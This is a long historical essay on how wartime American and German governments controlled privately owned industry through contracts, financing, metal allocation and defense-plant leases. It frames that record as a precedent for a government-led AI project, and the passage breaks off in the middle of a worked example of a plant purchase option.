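# Private industrialists under state mobilization in the Second World War, and what the record suggests for a government-led AI project

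## What could a wartime state ask of private industry?

Between 1939 and 1945 the United States and Nazi Germany turned most of their industry to war production and left nearly all of it in private hands. Companies mostly kept their managers, but officials in both countries decided what a large part of industry made and who got the metal to make it. Historians still disagree about how much power that left to owners and executives. People who discuss AI policy have returned to the question because some of them expect a government to take charge of the most capable AI systems for national security reasons, while private companies own the computers and employ the people who build such systems. The war offers two large, well-documented cases of states directing industry they did not own, one in a democracy and one in a dictatorship.

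### Who owned industry on the eve of war

A fairly small number of corporations dominated American manufacturing. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means projected that 200 companies would carry on 79 percent of all corporate activity by 1950 if corporate wealth kept growing as it had from 1909 to 1929. Worry about such concentration was widespread. In the late 1930s the federal Temporary National Economic Committee ran a "monopoly investigation", and *A Concentration of Private Power without Equal in History* lists concentration and the fate of small business among the investigation's themes.

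Military orders were also concentrated in a few large firms. Through December 1940, 20 firms received 60 percent of contracts and 100 firms received 86.4 percent, according to the official history quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Neglect of small business at the start of WWII* (2020). Favoritism explains some of this. The blog also points to the rules that contracting officers worked under. An officer who spread an order over many small firms raised the odds that at least one would fail to deliver, and he bore that risk personally.

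German industry also had very large firms, including the Krupp family's steel and arms company and IG Farben, a chemical corporation formed by merger in 1925. The German state was already more involved in the economy than the American one, because the Depression had drawn it into banking and shipping. The Nazi Party's 1920 program called for nationalizing trusts and confiscating war profits, but Hitler quietly dropped these demands and in January 1932 assured businessmen in Düsseldorf that he supported private property. According to Bauerkämper (2022), in *Fascism and Capitalism*, his regime at first tightened the state's control of the shipping lines until they were in effect nationalized. The lines returned to private ownership when tobacco industrialists bought them in 1941–42.

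### Why neither state could arm itself

The US Army had six permanent arsenals, each specializing in one class of weapon, which could supply only a peacetime army. According to *World War II*, a history of Ford's assembly plant at Richmond, California, the American government sponsored no private arms specialist comparable to Vickers in Britain or Krupp in Germany. The Army's Ordnance Department designed weapons and bought most of them from ordinary manufacturers. After some twenty years of small budgets, it had, as *Time* put it, "almost no practice with production". The Army had fewer than 200,000 men in 1939, and some went on maneuvers with broomsticks for rifles.

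The shortage of people who could run factories was worse than the shortage of factories. The Army had opened an Industrial College in 1924, and its founders hoped that officers would one day direct the war industries. Gropman reports in *Industrial Mobilization* that the college had trained about 1,000 officers by December 1941, and that its graduates made up at most 2 percent of the 25,000 who worked in Army procurement during the war. Hugh Johnson, who had helped to run mobilization in the First World War, complained with some justice that most of the instructors "never even ran a peanut stand". Army planners had surveyed 30,000 firms by 1940, so they had a fair idea of where the factories were, but they didn't know how to make what those factories produced.

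The peace treaty of 1919 had forced Germany to close its state arsenals. Private firms such as Krupp could make guns, but a long war also required fuel and rubber, which Germany mostly imported. The people who knew how to make both from coal worked for IG Farben. By 1932 the company had reached its targets for the volume and cost of synthetic gasoline at its Leuna works, but it had lost almost $40 million in the process. Carl Bosch, who chaired its supervisory board, asked the new government for help. The dictatorship could have confiscated the plant, but it would still have needed the company's chemists. In December 1933 it guaranteed producers a price and a buyer, and capped their profit.

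American law set a further limit. Members of Congress introduced at least ten bills in the 1920s for drafting manpower or controlling prices and industry in wartime, and none passed. War Department lawyers kept drafting others, including one for acquiring private property of all kinds, but *The Army and Industrial Manpower* (Fairchild and Grossman, 1959) recounts that by 1930 the department had stopped asking for such laws in peacetime. Its plan that year stated that "the methods and customs of peace must be employed as far as practicable". So when President Roosevelt wanted weapons in quantity, he needed companies to convert their plants willingly. The National WWII Museum's *Becoming the Arsenal of Democracy* gives this as his reason for recruiting executives, starting with William Knudsen, the president of General Motors.

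### Ownership, operating control and policy control

Ownership, operating control and policy control of an industry were separated during the war, and phrases like "took over" and "in private hands" don't distinguish between them. Ownership is the legal claim to an asset, its income and the proceeds of its sale. Operating control is the power to run a plant day to day, including hiring and dismissing workers, choosing methods and settling engineering questions. Policy control is the power to decide what the plant produces, for whom, and with which scarce materials.

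A hypothetical aircraft company builds small passenger planes in 1938. Its shareholders own the factory, and its managers run it and decide what to build. Four years later the government wants bombers, so a federal corporation pays for a much larger factory next door and leases it to the company. The state owns the new building and its machine tools. Operating control stays private, because the company's engineers lay out the assembly line and its foremen hire the workers. Policy control moves to a board in Washington, which decides that the factory will build bombers rather than trainers and how much aluminum it will receive each quarter.

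Suppose a labor dispute stops work at the old factory, and the Army takes possession of it for two months. An officer takes operating control, at least formally, but the shareholders keep their title. After the war, who can buy the new factory, and at what price, matters more than anything the Washington board decided.

Control of a plant was not always clearly divided. Ford owned and operated the Richmond plant, which assembled jeeps and prepared tanks for shipment, but an Ordnance Department officer officially commanded it. "Command" there could mean anything from running the assembly line to signing for the tanks. A cap on profit, like the one on synthetic fuel, can also weaken ownership, because the owner keeps the plant but loses part of what makes it worth owning.

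### The instruments, from mildest to harshest

A government that wants something from a private firm has a range of means, which run roughly as follows in order of legal force.

1. Orders and contracts. The state offers to buy, and the firm can refuse.
2. Finance. The state lends money, guarantees a price, or builds a factory and leases it out, so that a firm takes on work it would have thought too risky. German officials also applied compulsion here, as when they forced ten brown-coal producers together into a fuel company in October 1934.
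3. Priorities and allocation. Officials decide whose orders a supplier must fill first, or how many tons each user may have.
4. Price control. An agency limits what firms may charge, as the Office of Price Administration did in the United States. Owners keep whatever margin remains above their costs.
5. Taxation. The state takes a share of profits after the firm has earned them, and a high enough rate leaves owners with their title and little income.
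6. Seizure. The government takes possession of a business for a time and runs it, or tells its managers how to run it. The owner keeps the title and expects the plant back.
7. Expropriation. The state takes the title itself or forces its transfer to someone else, with or without compensation. The Nazi regime did this to Jewish owners under the name of Aryanization.

The ranking is by legal force, not by how much each measure hurts a firm. A firm that can't get steel may have to close within weeks, whereas a seized firm may carry on with the same foremen and customers. Priorities and allocation therefore deserve close attention, because they gave the state much of its control over industry even though they sound like paperwork.

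### How a steel quota decides which factory can work

Suppose a mill rolls 100 tons of steel a month, and three factories that make tanks, farm machinery and refrigerators each want 50. In peacetime the steel goes to whoever pays most. In wartime an official gives each order a rating. On the American list of late 1941, military items were rated A-1 and farm machinery somewhere between A-6 and A-10, while household refrigerators were not listed. The mill has to fill the tank order first and the farm-machinery order second, which leaves no steel for refrigerators.

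The refrigerator company has kept its owners and managers, and nobody has ordered it to make anything else. But it has no steel, and the obvious way to get some is to take a war contract that carries a priority rating. Whoever assigns the ratings therefore has policy control over all three factories, including the one that never dealt with the military.

A rating only gives a buyer a place in the queue, however. If two more tank factories turn up with A-1 orders for 50 tons each, the mill faces 150 tons of top-priority demand and still has 100 tons of steel. Something very close to this happened with copper. The United States used 1,002,000 short tons of it in 1940 and expected a supply of 1,752,000 tons in 1942, which looks ample. The Office of Production Management's *Report on Allocations and Priorities of War Materials* (1942) worked out that orders rated A-1 to A-10, at the rate of November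 1941, would absorb 1,708,000 tons. That left 44,000 tons for everyone else, less than a twentieth of what the country had used in 1940. (The A ratings also covered machine tools and health supplies, so the civilian loss was smaller than the figure suggests.)

Officials responded by moving from ratings to allocation, which assigns definite amounts of material to definite uses. A rating starts with the finished tank and passes down from the main contractor to the subcontractors and then the mill, while allocation starts at the mill and directs the metal upward. If separate offices made the allotments, a factory might get plenty of steel but no copper and be unable to work. The Office of Production Management therefore wanted each plant to list its needs for all scarce materials together, one quarter at a time. The Controlled Materials Plan of 1943 took quarterly allotment further. Under it,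 officials divided steel, copper and aluminum among fourteen "claimant agencies", including the War and Navy Departments and the Office of Civilian Supply (U.S. Naval Institute, 1943).

A third type of order cut demand. One limited refrigerator makers in the last five months of 1941 to 55 percent of their earlier average sales for large firms, 63 percent for medium-sized ones and 71 percent for small ones. Smaller firms got higher limits because they had more trouble finding war work.

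Private firms did much of the system's clerical work. When a contractor needed to pass a military rating on to its suppliers, an officer was supposed to fill out the form, but the contractor usually did it and had the officer countersign. Several thousand civilian applications also arrived every day, so it is hard to see how else the system could have run.

### Owners and executives

"Industrialist" covers people who had different things at stake. A founder who still ran his company, as Henry Ford had for decades, could lose both ownership and operating control. A large shareholder might choose the directors but never enter the plant. He stood to lose income, the value of his shares, and his say over who managed the company.

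Small savers had claims on industry or the banks but almost no influence over either. In Germany, the banks put deposits into government debt to pay for rearmament, so families with savings accounts financed it whether they wanted to or not. Bauerkämper notes that by 1945 the state owed about 390 billion Reichsmarks and people held savings they had found no way to spend.

Salaried executives were in a different position from owners. Berle and Means had argued that ownership of large American corporations had already drifted away from control, with scattered shareholders holding the stock and hired managers making the decisions. Such managers have knowledge and experience, and a state that is short of both will try to recruit them. Donald Nelson, a former Sears executive, came to head the War Production Board, which directed American industrial production from January 1942. Mobilization could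 thus cut into a shareholder's income while giving a manager more authority than he had ever had in business. Whether private industry gained or lost power in the war depends a good deal on whether one means its owners or its managers.

In Germany, Jewish founders and shareholders faced the loss of their property because of Nazi racial policy, however useful they were to rearmament.

### Dates, 1933 to 1946

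German firms had worked under state control of trade and foreign currency for about five years before the American government set up its first mobilization agency, in August 1939. Gropman counts four American agencies that failed before the attack on Pearl Harbor, and the government did not create the final supervising body until May 1943. Part of the delay came from a struggle for control of the defense program. *Laying Administrative Foundations*, an official history, describes industrial and financial groups, mostly backed by the War and Navy Departments, competing for that control in late 1940 with groups that wanted to protect their gains from the preceding years.

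| Year | United States (mainly after Gropman and *Laying Administrative Foundations*) | Germany (mainly after Bauerkämper) |
|---|---|---|
| 1933 | Army and Navy planners complete a new industrial mobilization plan | Hitler becomes chancellor; the regime suppresses trade unions and guarantees a price for synthetic fuel |
| 1934 | Planning continues on paper | The "New Plan" extends state control of trade and foreign currency |
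| 1936 | Planners revise the mobilization plan | The Four Year Plan begins, to ready the economy for war |
| 1937–38 | No mobilization agency yet | The state sets up its own steel group, the Reichswerke Hermann Göring |
| 1939 | The War Resources Board starts work in August | Germany invades Poland in September |
| 1940 | Roosevelt appoints a defense advisory commission in May | Germany conquers most of western Europe |
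| 1941 | The Office of Production Management opens in January; Lend-Lease becomes law in March; Japan attacks Pearl Harbor in December | Germany invades the Soviet Union; IG Farben establishes a factory at Auschwitz |
| 1942 | The War Production Board replaces the Office of Production Management in January | Albert Speer takes charge of munitions |
| 1943 | The Controlled Materials Plan and the Office of War Mobilization begin | Speer's authority widens to all armaments |
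| 1944 | Munitions output passes its peak | Hitler promises industrialists in June that private property will survive the war |
| 1945 | Japan surrenders; the War Production Board closes | Germany surrenders in May |
| 1946 | Senator James Murray presents a report on wartime economic concentration | The Nuremberg tribunal sentences Speer to twenty years in prison |

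## Who ran American war production?

The War Production Board (WPB) was the fifth body President Roosevelt set up to direct industry, and the first with broad powers under a single head. Its head, Donald Nelson, left much of his authority with the Army and Navy. Military officers still decided what to buy and from whom, while the board's civilians, many of them on leave from large companies, allocated materials.

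### From the Advisory Commission to the WPB

Gropman explains that the interwar officers who hoped to direct war industry themselves thought it had been a mistake to leave it to financiers such as Bernard Baruch, who ran the War Industries Board in 1918. A 1934 proposal would have staffed the first wartime agency with Army and Navy officers. Roosevelt wouldn't put the economy under military officers and was still uncomfortable with the idea after Pearl Harbor.

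Roosevelt brought in businessmen but gave them little power at first. The commission of May 1940 could only advise. In January 1941, *Executive Order 8629* (ibiblio) created the Office of Production Management. Roosevelt named William Knudsen of General Motors its director general and Sidney Hillman, a union leader, the associate who would share the administrative work. The secretaries of War and the Navy were the other two members. In late August he added a Supply Priorities and Allocations Board to settle competing claims. That left two bodies at the top, and neither was generally considered satisfactory.

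Roosevelt announced Nelson's appointment on 13 January 1942. Executive Order 9024 established the War Production Board (WPB) on 16 January, and a second order abolished the Office of Production Management on 24 January (National Archives, *Guide to Federal Records*). That second order also gave Nelson the president's authority under a 1916 law to place compulsory orders with factories. *War Production in 1944*, by the board's last chairman, Krug (1945), quotes its mandate to "exercise general direction over the war procurement and production program".

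Nelson personally held all these powers. The board that gave the agency its name met weekly to advise him but couldn't outvote him. Knudsen went to the War Department as a lieutenant general to advise on production, and Hillman soon dropped out.

### What the Army and Navy kept

Nelson could have taken over military purchasing, and many people urged him to. ibiblio's *Defensive War*, part of an official history by the federal Bureau of the Budget, gives two reasons why he refused. War production had already reached $2.2 billion a month, and he thought a change of buyers would slow it. He also told the Senate that he could never have recruited good men for a buying office, because businessmen who awarded contracts would have exposed themselves to "great criticism". So fear of conflicts of interest helped keep contracting in military hands. The separation was incomplete, however, since Nelson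 encouraged his ablest procurement men to transfer to the services.

The services also decided, in broad outline, what the country would make. Nelson found that neither the Army nor the Navy had a comprehensive plan, and he judged that waiting for one would take too long. In March 1942 he let the Army-Navy Munitions Board, the services' joint supply body, assign all military priorities as well.

Congress had by then removed the usual limit on military buying, which was money. It appropriated almost $100 billion within six months, and in the first half of 1942 the procurement agencies placed more than $100 billion of contracts, more than the whole economy had ever produced in a year of peace. A contractor with a high priority rating could extend it to any material he thought he needed, so firms soon held top-priority claims to more metal than existed. A priority became a "hunting license",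 in the words of the history on ibiblio. Locomotive works switched to making tanks when the country needed locomotives more, and the officers responsible for tanks didn't know it.

Economists and statisticians at the War Production Board (WPB) calculated how far military orders exceeded industry's capacity. According to ibiblio's *Full Tide of War*, the services' programs for 1942 came to about $60 billion, against an estimated capacity of $40 billion. In October Robert Nathan, who led the WPB's Planning Committee, reported that the $115 billion of programs for 1943 were also impossible. The services gave way slowly. The Army cut its 1942 supply program from $62 billion in February to $31 billion in November, roughly what it got. The services chose their own cuts to meet the ceiling the civilians had set.

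The military tried twice in six months to gain more control over war production. In December 1941 the service secretaries and chiefs of staff proposed a new priorities committee with most of the civilians removed. In May 1942 General Brehon Somervell, who ran Army supply, sent Donald Nelson, the chairman of the War Production Board (WPB), a plan to put the board under the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Nelson rejected it and wrote that the "battle for production" was his responsibility, much as military battles were the chiefs'. Roosevelt and Congress never gave the services final control. But officers sat on the WPB's main committees and worked in its offices, where they could delay decisions they disliked.

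### How the Controlled Materials Plan divided the metal

In the summer and autumn of 1942, scores and perhaps hundreds of production lines stopped briefly because materials had run out. The War Production Board was already trying a remedy called the Production Requirements Plan. Manufacturers reported their orders, stocks and metal needs to Washington, where officials authorized purchases plant by plant. The Army and some large industrialists called the plan unworkable. Opponents pointed out that a component maker often did not know where its products would end up, and that a firm could lose its metal if its form got lost. The Army may also have objected because the plan would have replaced its own system of priorities.

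In September Nelson appointed Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who chaired the Army-Navy Munitions Board, as a vice chairman of the WPB. Eberstadt gathered the rival parties behind locked doors, with some British advisers who had flown over to explain how Britain rationed steel. They produced the Controlled Materials Plan, which the WPB announced on 2 November 1942 and put fully into effect in July 1943. It covered steel, copper and aluminum, and it worked quarter by quarter:

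1. Each claimant agency, such as the Army or the Maritime Commission, converted its production program into tons of each metal.
2. The WPB's Requirements Committee, with Eberstadt presiding, added up the claims, compared them with the expected supply and cut them to fit. Nelson had the final say.
3. Each agency received a lump sum of each metal.
4. The agency divided its metal among its prime contractors, the firms that dealt with it directly.
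5. Each prime contractor passed part of its allotment to its subcontractors, who did the same for theirs, down to the last firm in the chain.
6. The WPB itself dealt with repairs, mines, mills and most civilian production, where the chain of contracts would have been too long to follow.

Suppose the mills can supply 1,000 tons of steel next quarter and the agencies ask for 1,500. The committee gives the Army 500 of the 700 tons it wanted. The Army allots 100 of those to a tank builder, which keeps 70 and passes 30 to the firm that makes its axles. The axle maker can now order 30 tons. Under the old system it could have taken its top rating to the mill and asked for 60, and so could every other firm with the same rating. (The Bureau of the Budget's history counts twelve claimants, while the Naval Institute's article of 1943 has fourteen.)

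The plan kept total allotments of metal within the supply, but it also moved many decisions out of the WPB. The services chose which contractors got metal, and the contractors chose how much each supplier got. A large company with a prime contract therefore had a small amount of delegated state power over its own subcontractors, within limits that Washington reset every three months.

A shipyard could have all its steel and still wait for valves or motors, so Roosevelt and Nelson recruited Charles E. Wilson, who resigned as president of General Electric and arrived at about the same time as Eberstadt. The Army had welcomed Eberstadt, but it resisted Wilson openly and covertly because he meant to recover the control over production schedules that the WPB had let lapse. Under the eventual compromise, Wilson directed military production scheduling, with officers on his executive committee, and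 issued his orders through the services.

Scheduling restricted private managers more than metal quotas did. From February 1943 nobody could order the scarcest components without the WPB's approval. The board could name the plant that would fill the order, and the manufacturer had to accept it if the buyer met the regular price and terms. Officials could also move orders from an overloaded plant to one with room. A valve maker in 1943 still hired the workers and ran the machines, but he had lost much of his usual choice over which customers to take on and whom to serve first.

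### Dollar-a-year men

Many of the people who operated these controls were dollar-a-year executives, whose companies kept paying them while they worked for the government. Time described them as taking "the Government's symbolic dollar but still drawing industry's thousands". Nelson defended the practice before a Senate committee on 28 January 1942, two weeks after he took over. He needed such men for their knowledge of business, according to the Truman Library (1942), and he accused the committee of frightening them away. Glotzer (1942), a hostile Trotskyist writer, paraphrased him as also arguing that nobody could expect qualified men to give up their private incomes for government salaries of about $10,000 a year.

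Nelson set two rules to limit conflicts of interest. No one from industry could make a decision that involved his own company, and no one could head the WPB branch for an industry he had come directly from. The second rule left many branches under men who knew little or nothing about the industry they were supposed to direct, which weakened Nelson's main argument for employing men from industry. A former steel executive in charge of textiles would still know how to organize a large business, but he would have to learn from textile manufacturers which mills could make what.

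The WPB got part of the knowledge it lacked from industry advisory committees, and it eventually had more than 750 of them. Members paid their own expenses and received no confidential information, and the board excluded the paid staff of trade associations. The committees could only advise, unlike the committees of industrialists that Albert Speer used in Germany.

Oil was an exception. Interior Secretary Harold Ickes, whom Roosevelt had put in charge of petroleum, chose his deputy from the oil industry. He used committees of oil companies to plan and carry out programs, under an agreement with the Justice Department about antitrust law. According to the history on ibiblio, his agency relied on the organized oil industry to run itself, and the transport office did the same with the railroads. American practice ranged from rules meant to keep executives away from their own trades to something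 close to self-government by industry.

Labor had a much smaller role. Nelson appointed union men as advisers and later made two of them vice chairmen, but they still felt "on the outside looking in". Most couldn't leave their unions for full-time government work. A corporation could spare an executive for years and keep paying him, which most unions and small firms couldn't do. This alone would have tilted the WPB toward big business, even if nobody intended it.

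### Wealth or managerial skill?

Knudsen, Nelson and Wilson were all hired managers who had neither founded nor inherited their companies. Knudsen had made his name in mass production, Nelson had bought goods for Sears from many manufacturers, and Wilson had risen through the factories of General Electric. They were well paid and probably comfortable, but their contribution in Washington was their experience of large organizations.

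The dollar-a-year system supports the same conclusion. Nelson's argument about salaries makes sense only if the men he wanted depended on their company pay. A man who lived on dividends could have accepted a government salary of $10,000 without much trouble, since his other income would have continued.

Skill at running a factory didn't guarantee success in Washington. Knudsen did much to expand the country's plant, but he shared the leadership of an organization that had too little authority. Eberstadt, a financier who was good at getting rival parties to agree, devised the most effective system for allocating metal. Floyd Odlum, a very rich financier, ran a well-publicized campaign to bring small manufacturers into war work, but Nelson dropped it when he took over. The government wanted people who could get large organizations to cooperate, and neither wealth nor an engineering background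 was a reliable sign of that ability.

### The Truman Committee's charge

Harry Truman, a Democratic senator from Missouri who had once owned a small business, persuaded the Senate in March 1941 to create a committee on the defense program. It began with seven members and $15,000. Its report of 15 January 1942 called for a single head of war production and criticized the dollar-a-year men. Roosevelt had announced Nelson's appointment two days earlier, and a contemporary newspaper, preserved by Utah Digital Newspapers, said the report had probably forced the decision.

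The U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program* quotes the committee's clearest statement of the charge, made in June 1942, that executives were "unable to divorce themselves from their subconscious gravitation to their own industries". This is subtler than an accusation of corruption, and Nelson's first rule doesn't really answer it. An official barred from deciding a case about his own company could still feel, after thirty years in manufacturing, that it was too early to close down a profitable civilian line. Nelson's second rule helps more, but an executive from one consumer-goods industry may well sympathize with another.

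Three disputes allow a rough test.

#### Converting civilian plants

Car makers kept building civilian cars until February 1942, and other manufacturers also kept making consumer goods. About 15 percent of American industrial production served military purposes at the outbreak of war. Critics blamed executives in Washington who wanted "business as usual".

The delay was also official policy. In March 1941, a regulation of the Office of Production Management required its production division to cause "as little disruption to civilian requirements" as its work allowed. Knudsen signed it, but so did Hillman and the heads of the two military departments. Before Pearl Harbor the services could order only what Congress had funded, so a car company that stopped making cars in the summer of 1941 might have had nothing else to make.

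After Pearl Harbor these excuses were weaker. Car assembly had already stopped when Robert Guthrie, a businessman in the WPB, resigned on 14 March 1942 in protest at the slow conversion of plants that made refrigerators, radios, carpets and some textiles. The WPB's own Planning Committee in effect agreed with him on important points. Orders restricting civilian production then "began to pour out", and many of the executives who had wanted a slow conversion left. On 21 April Nelson told the Senate that conversion would be complete by the end of May.

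That speed is the best evidence for the committee's charge, because the board had held most of the necessary powers since January. Part of the change came from the surge in military orders that spring, which gave manufacturers something to convert to. Even so, a public resignation seems to have accomplished in five weeks what internal argument had not. Nelson had pushed for conversion harder than his industry branches did. The Office of Civilian Supply, under Leon Henderson and Joseph Wiener, was the strongest advocate of speed inside the WPB and its most effective critic of special interests.

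#### Expanding steel and aluminum

Before Pearl Harbor, steel companies resisted calls for new mills. Gano Dunn, an engineer advising the government, told Roosevelt in early 1941 that existing capacity would be enough, but he had to revise his figures within months. Alcoa, the only American producer of new aluminum until that year, had given similar assurances about aluminum. Both industries had a commercial reason to be cautious about expanding, as they had spent much of the 1930s with idle capacity and expected to have excess capacity again after the war. An executive's forecast that the country needed no more steel could be sincere and still serve the company's interests.

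The conflict of interest here arose mainly because officials depended on the companies for estimates of what the companies could make. Rules about who signed which decision couldn't fix that. A government without its own engineers and statisticians will have the same problem, however honest its advisers are.

But expansion could go too far. By March 1942 the Planning Committee was warning that the country had started more factories than it could ever use, and it repeated the warning in May and June. New plants consumed steel that shipyards needed immediately. In April the WPB banned further expansion without its approval, although projects that the services requested still passed automatically. A steel executive who opposed a new mill was probably wrong in 1940 but might have been right by mid-1942.

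#### Restarting civilian production

In 1944 materials and factory space were no longer scarce, some military programs were shrinking, and many people expected Germany to collapse within months. Nelson wanted to let plants without war work return to civilian production. The armed services opposed him, as did some of the WPB's own executives, most prominently Wilson. Critics of big business suspected a commercial motive, because large firms were still busy with war orders and an early restart would have let smaller competitors into their markets first.

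The quarrel ended in August, when Roosevelt sent Nelson on a mission to China and Wilson resigned. The WPB adopted a limited version of Nelson's idea, called "spot authorization", which let a plant take up civilian work when its military contracts were cut back, provided it stayed ready to return to war production. Then the fighting in Europe proved harder than expected, the services raised their demands sharply, and by the end of the year the board had halted nearly every step toward civilian production.

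Krug, who succeeded Nelson, reported that cutbacks and rumors of cutbacks had already led workers to leave war plants, which couldn't quickly replace them. This supports the services' argument, because labor was the one resource still in short supply, and workers who left for civilian factories were hard to get back. But Krug was defending his own agency, and delay suited the large contractors as well as the generals. One would expect the same outcome whether the executives were protecting their markets or sincerely putting the war first, so this dispute is weaker evidence of their motives than the other two.

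### Can the contracts settle it?

The economists Paul Rhode, James Snyder and Koleman Strumpf compared military supply contracts across American states. They found that a state's prewar industrial capacity, including its capacity to build aircraft, strongly predicted how much it received in contracts, and that electoral politics mattered much less. This is good evidence against the idea that Roosevelt distributed war orders to win votes.

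State totals can't show whether executives favored their own firms, because General Motors and a small machine shop in the same Michigan town count toward the same total. To test for favoritism, a study would have to link the former employers of WPB officials to particular contracts, allotments and conversion orders, and compare those firms with similar ones that had no former employees at the WPB. It would also have to account for the fact that the WPB recruited from the companies most able to do war work, which would have won large orders anyway.

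### An alliance, or a demanding customer?

Historians have drawn opposite lessons from this record. Paul Koistinen sees an alliance between large corporations and the military, in which businessmen staffed the civilian agencies, officers kept control of contracting, and together they had more power than New Dealers, labor and small business. Mark Wilson argues in *Destructive Creation* that business and government were "reluctant, contentious, and even bitter partners". In his account, the state audited its suppliers, changed its specifications and cancelled contracts, and firms resented the state more than they admitted in public.

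In a review of the book, Jaworski (2017) finds much of this convincing. He points to the growing number of government inspectors and auditors inside the plants, and to 1944 surveys showing that businesses had become wary of the costs of government work. He also accepts Wilson's claim that the heroic story of corporate mobilization owed a lot to wartime publicity by companies and trade groups. In another review, Duncan (2017) is more doubtful. He notes that Wilson's own evidence includes agencies headed by business leaders and industry's growing dependence on government investment.

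The reviewers also disagree about small firms. Jaworski thinks Wilson shows that subcontractors played a vital part and that historians have overrated the large corporations. Duncan replies that large firms dominated the prime contracts and that conversion was very expensive for medium-sized ones. Both can be right about the numbers. Under the Controlled Materials Plan, thousands of small firms did war work but got their metal from a bigger company. That dependence matters more than the number of subcontractors in judging who had power.

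Koistinen's reading fits the Army's support for Eberstadt's plan, and it fits 1944, when officers and corporate executives took the same side. But it doesn't explain why the Army spent the autumn of 1942 fighting over production schedules with Charles E. Wilson, who had just left the top job at General Electric, or why it kept complaining that a board full of businessmen was soft on civilians. Mark Wilson's evidence of resentment is real, but executives can resent government auditors and still have great influence over policy. General Electric filled in the government's forms like other companies, while its former president was in Washington deciding which factories would get motors.

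## Who paid for the new American factories, and who owned them afterwards?

The federal government paid for most of the new factories that American companies ran during the war. White (1949), in *Financing Industrial Expansion for War*, puts total spending on industrial facilities at about $25 billion, of which the government financed two-thirds directly. In the First World War it had financed about a tenth of a $6 billion expansion. The comparison exaggerates the change, because in 1917–18 the Army often let contractors add the cost of a new plant to the price of their goods, so the public paid for plants that the contractors kept. Officials in 1940 didn't want to repeat this, but they had to find companies willing to build.

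### Why companies held back in 1940

In May 1940 Roosevelt called for at least 50,000 planes a year. American firms had built about 30,000 aircraft since the Wright brothers' first flight, and only three firms made high-performance engines, according to *When the Government Owned Factories*, a spring 2026 study in American Affairs. A company that built an engine plant for this program couldn't know whether it would have any customers in 1943, because the United States was still at peace and a change in the European war could have ended the orders.

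Manufacturers had also spent ten years with idle capacity. Steinmeyer (1969), in *Disposition of Surplus War Property*, writes that they remembered 1918, when the government canceled contracts abruptly, left war inventories on their premises and paid their claims slowly or not at all. Eugene Grace, the head of Bethlehem Steel, agreed that the country would need bigger steelworks for a war. But he thought they would have no commercial value, so he said "we are not warranted in spending our stockholders' money" on them.

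Opposition to generous terms for contractors was another obstacle, along with fear of an idle plant. It arose that summer over an offer to the aircraft company Curtiss-Wright. William Knudsen asked the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a federal lending agency created during the Depression, to finance an engine plant near Cincinnati. Curtiss-Wright would have borrowed the whole cost at 3 percent and another $22 million in working capital interest-free. It would have repaid $800 for each engine it sold to the Army and Navy, pledged only the plant as collateral, and kept the plant after the war. Donald Nelson objected to giving contractors "a new or better plant, free".

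Curtiss-Wright turned the offer down because Congress had capped its profit at 8 percent of the contract price, and the $800 repayments would have inflated the profit on its books. The company risked little money on the building, since it would have owed nothing on engines it never sold. So a company could refuse even a very generous offer if the rest of the law made it awkward to accept.

### Tax relief for plants that companies built

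The government's first remedy, tax amortization, left ownership and most of the risk with the company. Ordinary tax rules allowed a firm to deduct about 5 percent of a building's cost and 10 percent of a machine's from its taxable profit each year. In October 1940 Congress let firms deduct 20 percent a year of the cost of plants that officials certified as necessary for defense, so a firm could write off the whole cost in five years.

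Firms used the tax break for some $6.5 billion of facilities, about a quarter of manufacturing investment just before and during the war. Most of the projects were small. The War Department's certificates covered less than $300,000 each on average, which suggests that the tax break worked best for additions to existing factories a company expected to need anyway. Delays made it less attractive at first, because both the civilian advisory commission and a military department had to approve each certificate. In October 1941 Congress left the decision to the military departments.

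Bankers and the commission's business wing also backed a contract under which the government repaid a company's construction costs in sixty monthly installments, which the company could borrow against. But the rules required the government to have the whole sum on hand from the start, so it was in effect paying interest on money it already had. Companies built only $342 million of facilities this way.

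### The Defense Plant Corporation

Clifford Durr, a lawyer at the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), thought the government should own the plants it paid for but couldn't run many of them itself in the time available. He proposed leasing them to existing companies, and in August 1940 the RFC created the Defense Plant Corporation (DPC) to do so. The DPC paid for the land, buildings and machines and kept the title, while each company ran its plant and often had an option to buy it later.

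The first lease went to the car maker Packard in September 1940. Packard was to make 800 Rolls-Royce aircraft engines a month, two-thirds of them for Britain. The DPC supplied up to $8 million of machinery for the American share and charged Packard $1,500 for each engine it delivered to the US government. Packard could include that $1,500 in its price, but it couldn't charge more for the use of the machines.

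The Defense Plant Corporation (DPC) rarely chose projects itself. A sponsor, usually the War Department or later the War Production Board, asked for a plant, and the DPC's small staff tried to act within twenty-four hours. According to Henderson's *Construction Activities of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation* (1946), in about 70 percent of cases the sponsor promised to reimburse a fixed share of the cost immediately and the rest if Congress later provided the money. This arrangement let sponsors start more plants than their budgets would have allowed. It also gave them less reason to watch the cost, and the DPC's postwar auditors complained of "excessive disregard" of it.

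The DPC had a cheaper way to get machine tools built. It promised to buy lathes, grinders and similar machines before any factory had ordered them, and paid toolmakers 30 percent in advance. When a manufacturer bought a tool, the government's order for it lapsed. These orders covered nearly half the machine tools made in the United States from 1941 to 1945, and the RFC had to keep very few of the tools.

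### A $10 million plant under each arrangement

Suppose a plant costs $10 million, half for buildings and half for machinery. The company pays 50 percent tax on its profits. Orders stop after two years, and nobody wants the plant in peacetime.

If the company built the plant with a tax certificate, it has spent $10 million and deducted $2 million in each of two years, saving $2 million in tax so far. If it has enough other profits, it can deduct the remaining $6 million and save another $3 million. The company then loses $5 million on the plant, before counting what it earned on the orders, and the Treasury gives up $5 million in tax. A company with no other profits would lose $8 million. Ordinary deductions would also have saved $5 million eventually, but at only $375,000 a year. The certificate therefore only gave the company its tax relief sooner, unless tax rates later fell, in which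 case it also saved the company more tax.

Under a DPC lease, the government spends the $10 million on the plant. The company pays rent of, say, $1 million a year and recovers it in the price of the goods it sells to the government. When the company returns the plant, it has lost nothing on it. The government has lost the whole $10 million, because the rent it received came out of what it paid for the goods.

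Now suppose that the war lasts four years and the plant is still useful. The private owner simply keeps it. The tenant has to look at its purchase option, which under the DPC's usual formula for plants at a money rent set the price at the higher of two sums:

1. Cost less depreciation. At 5 percent a year on the buildings and 10 percent on the machines, this gives $7 million.
2. Cost plus 4 percent interest a year, less the rent already paid and 4 percent interest on that rent. With simple interest and rent paid at each year's end, this gives $11.6 million minus $4.24 million, or $7.36 million.

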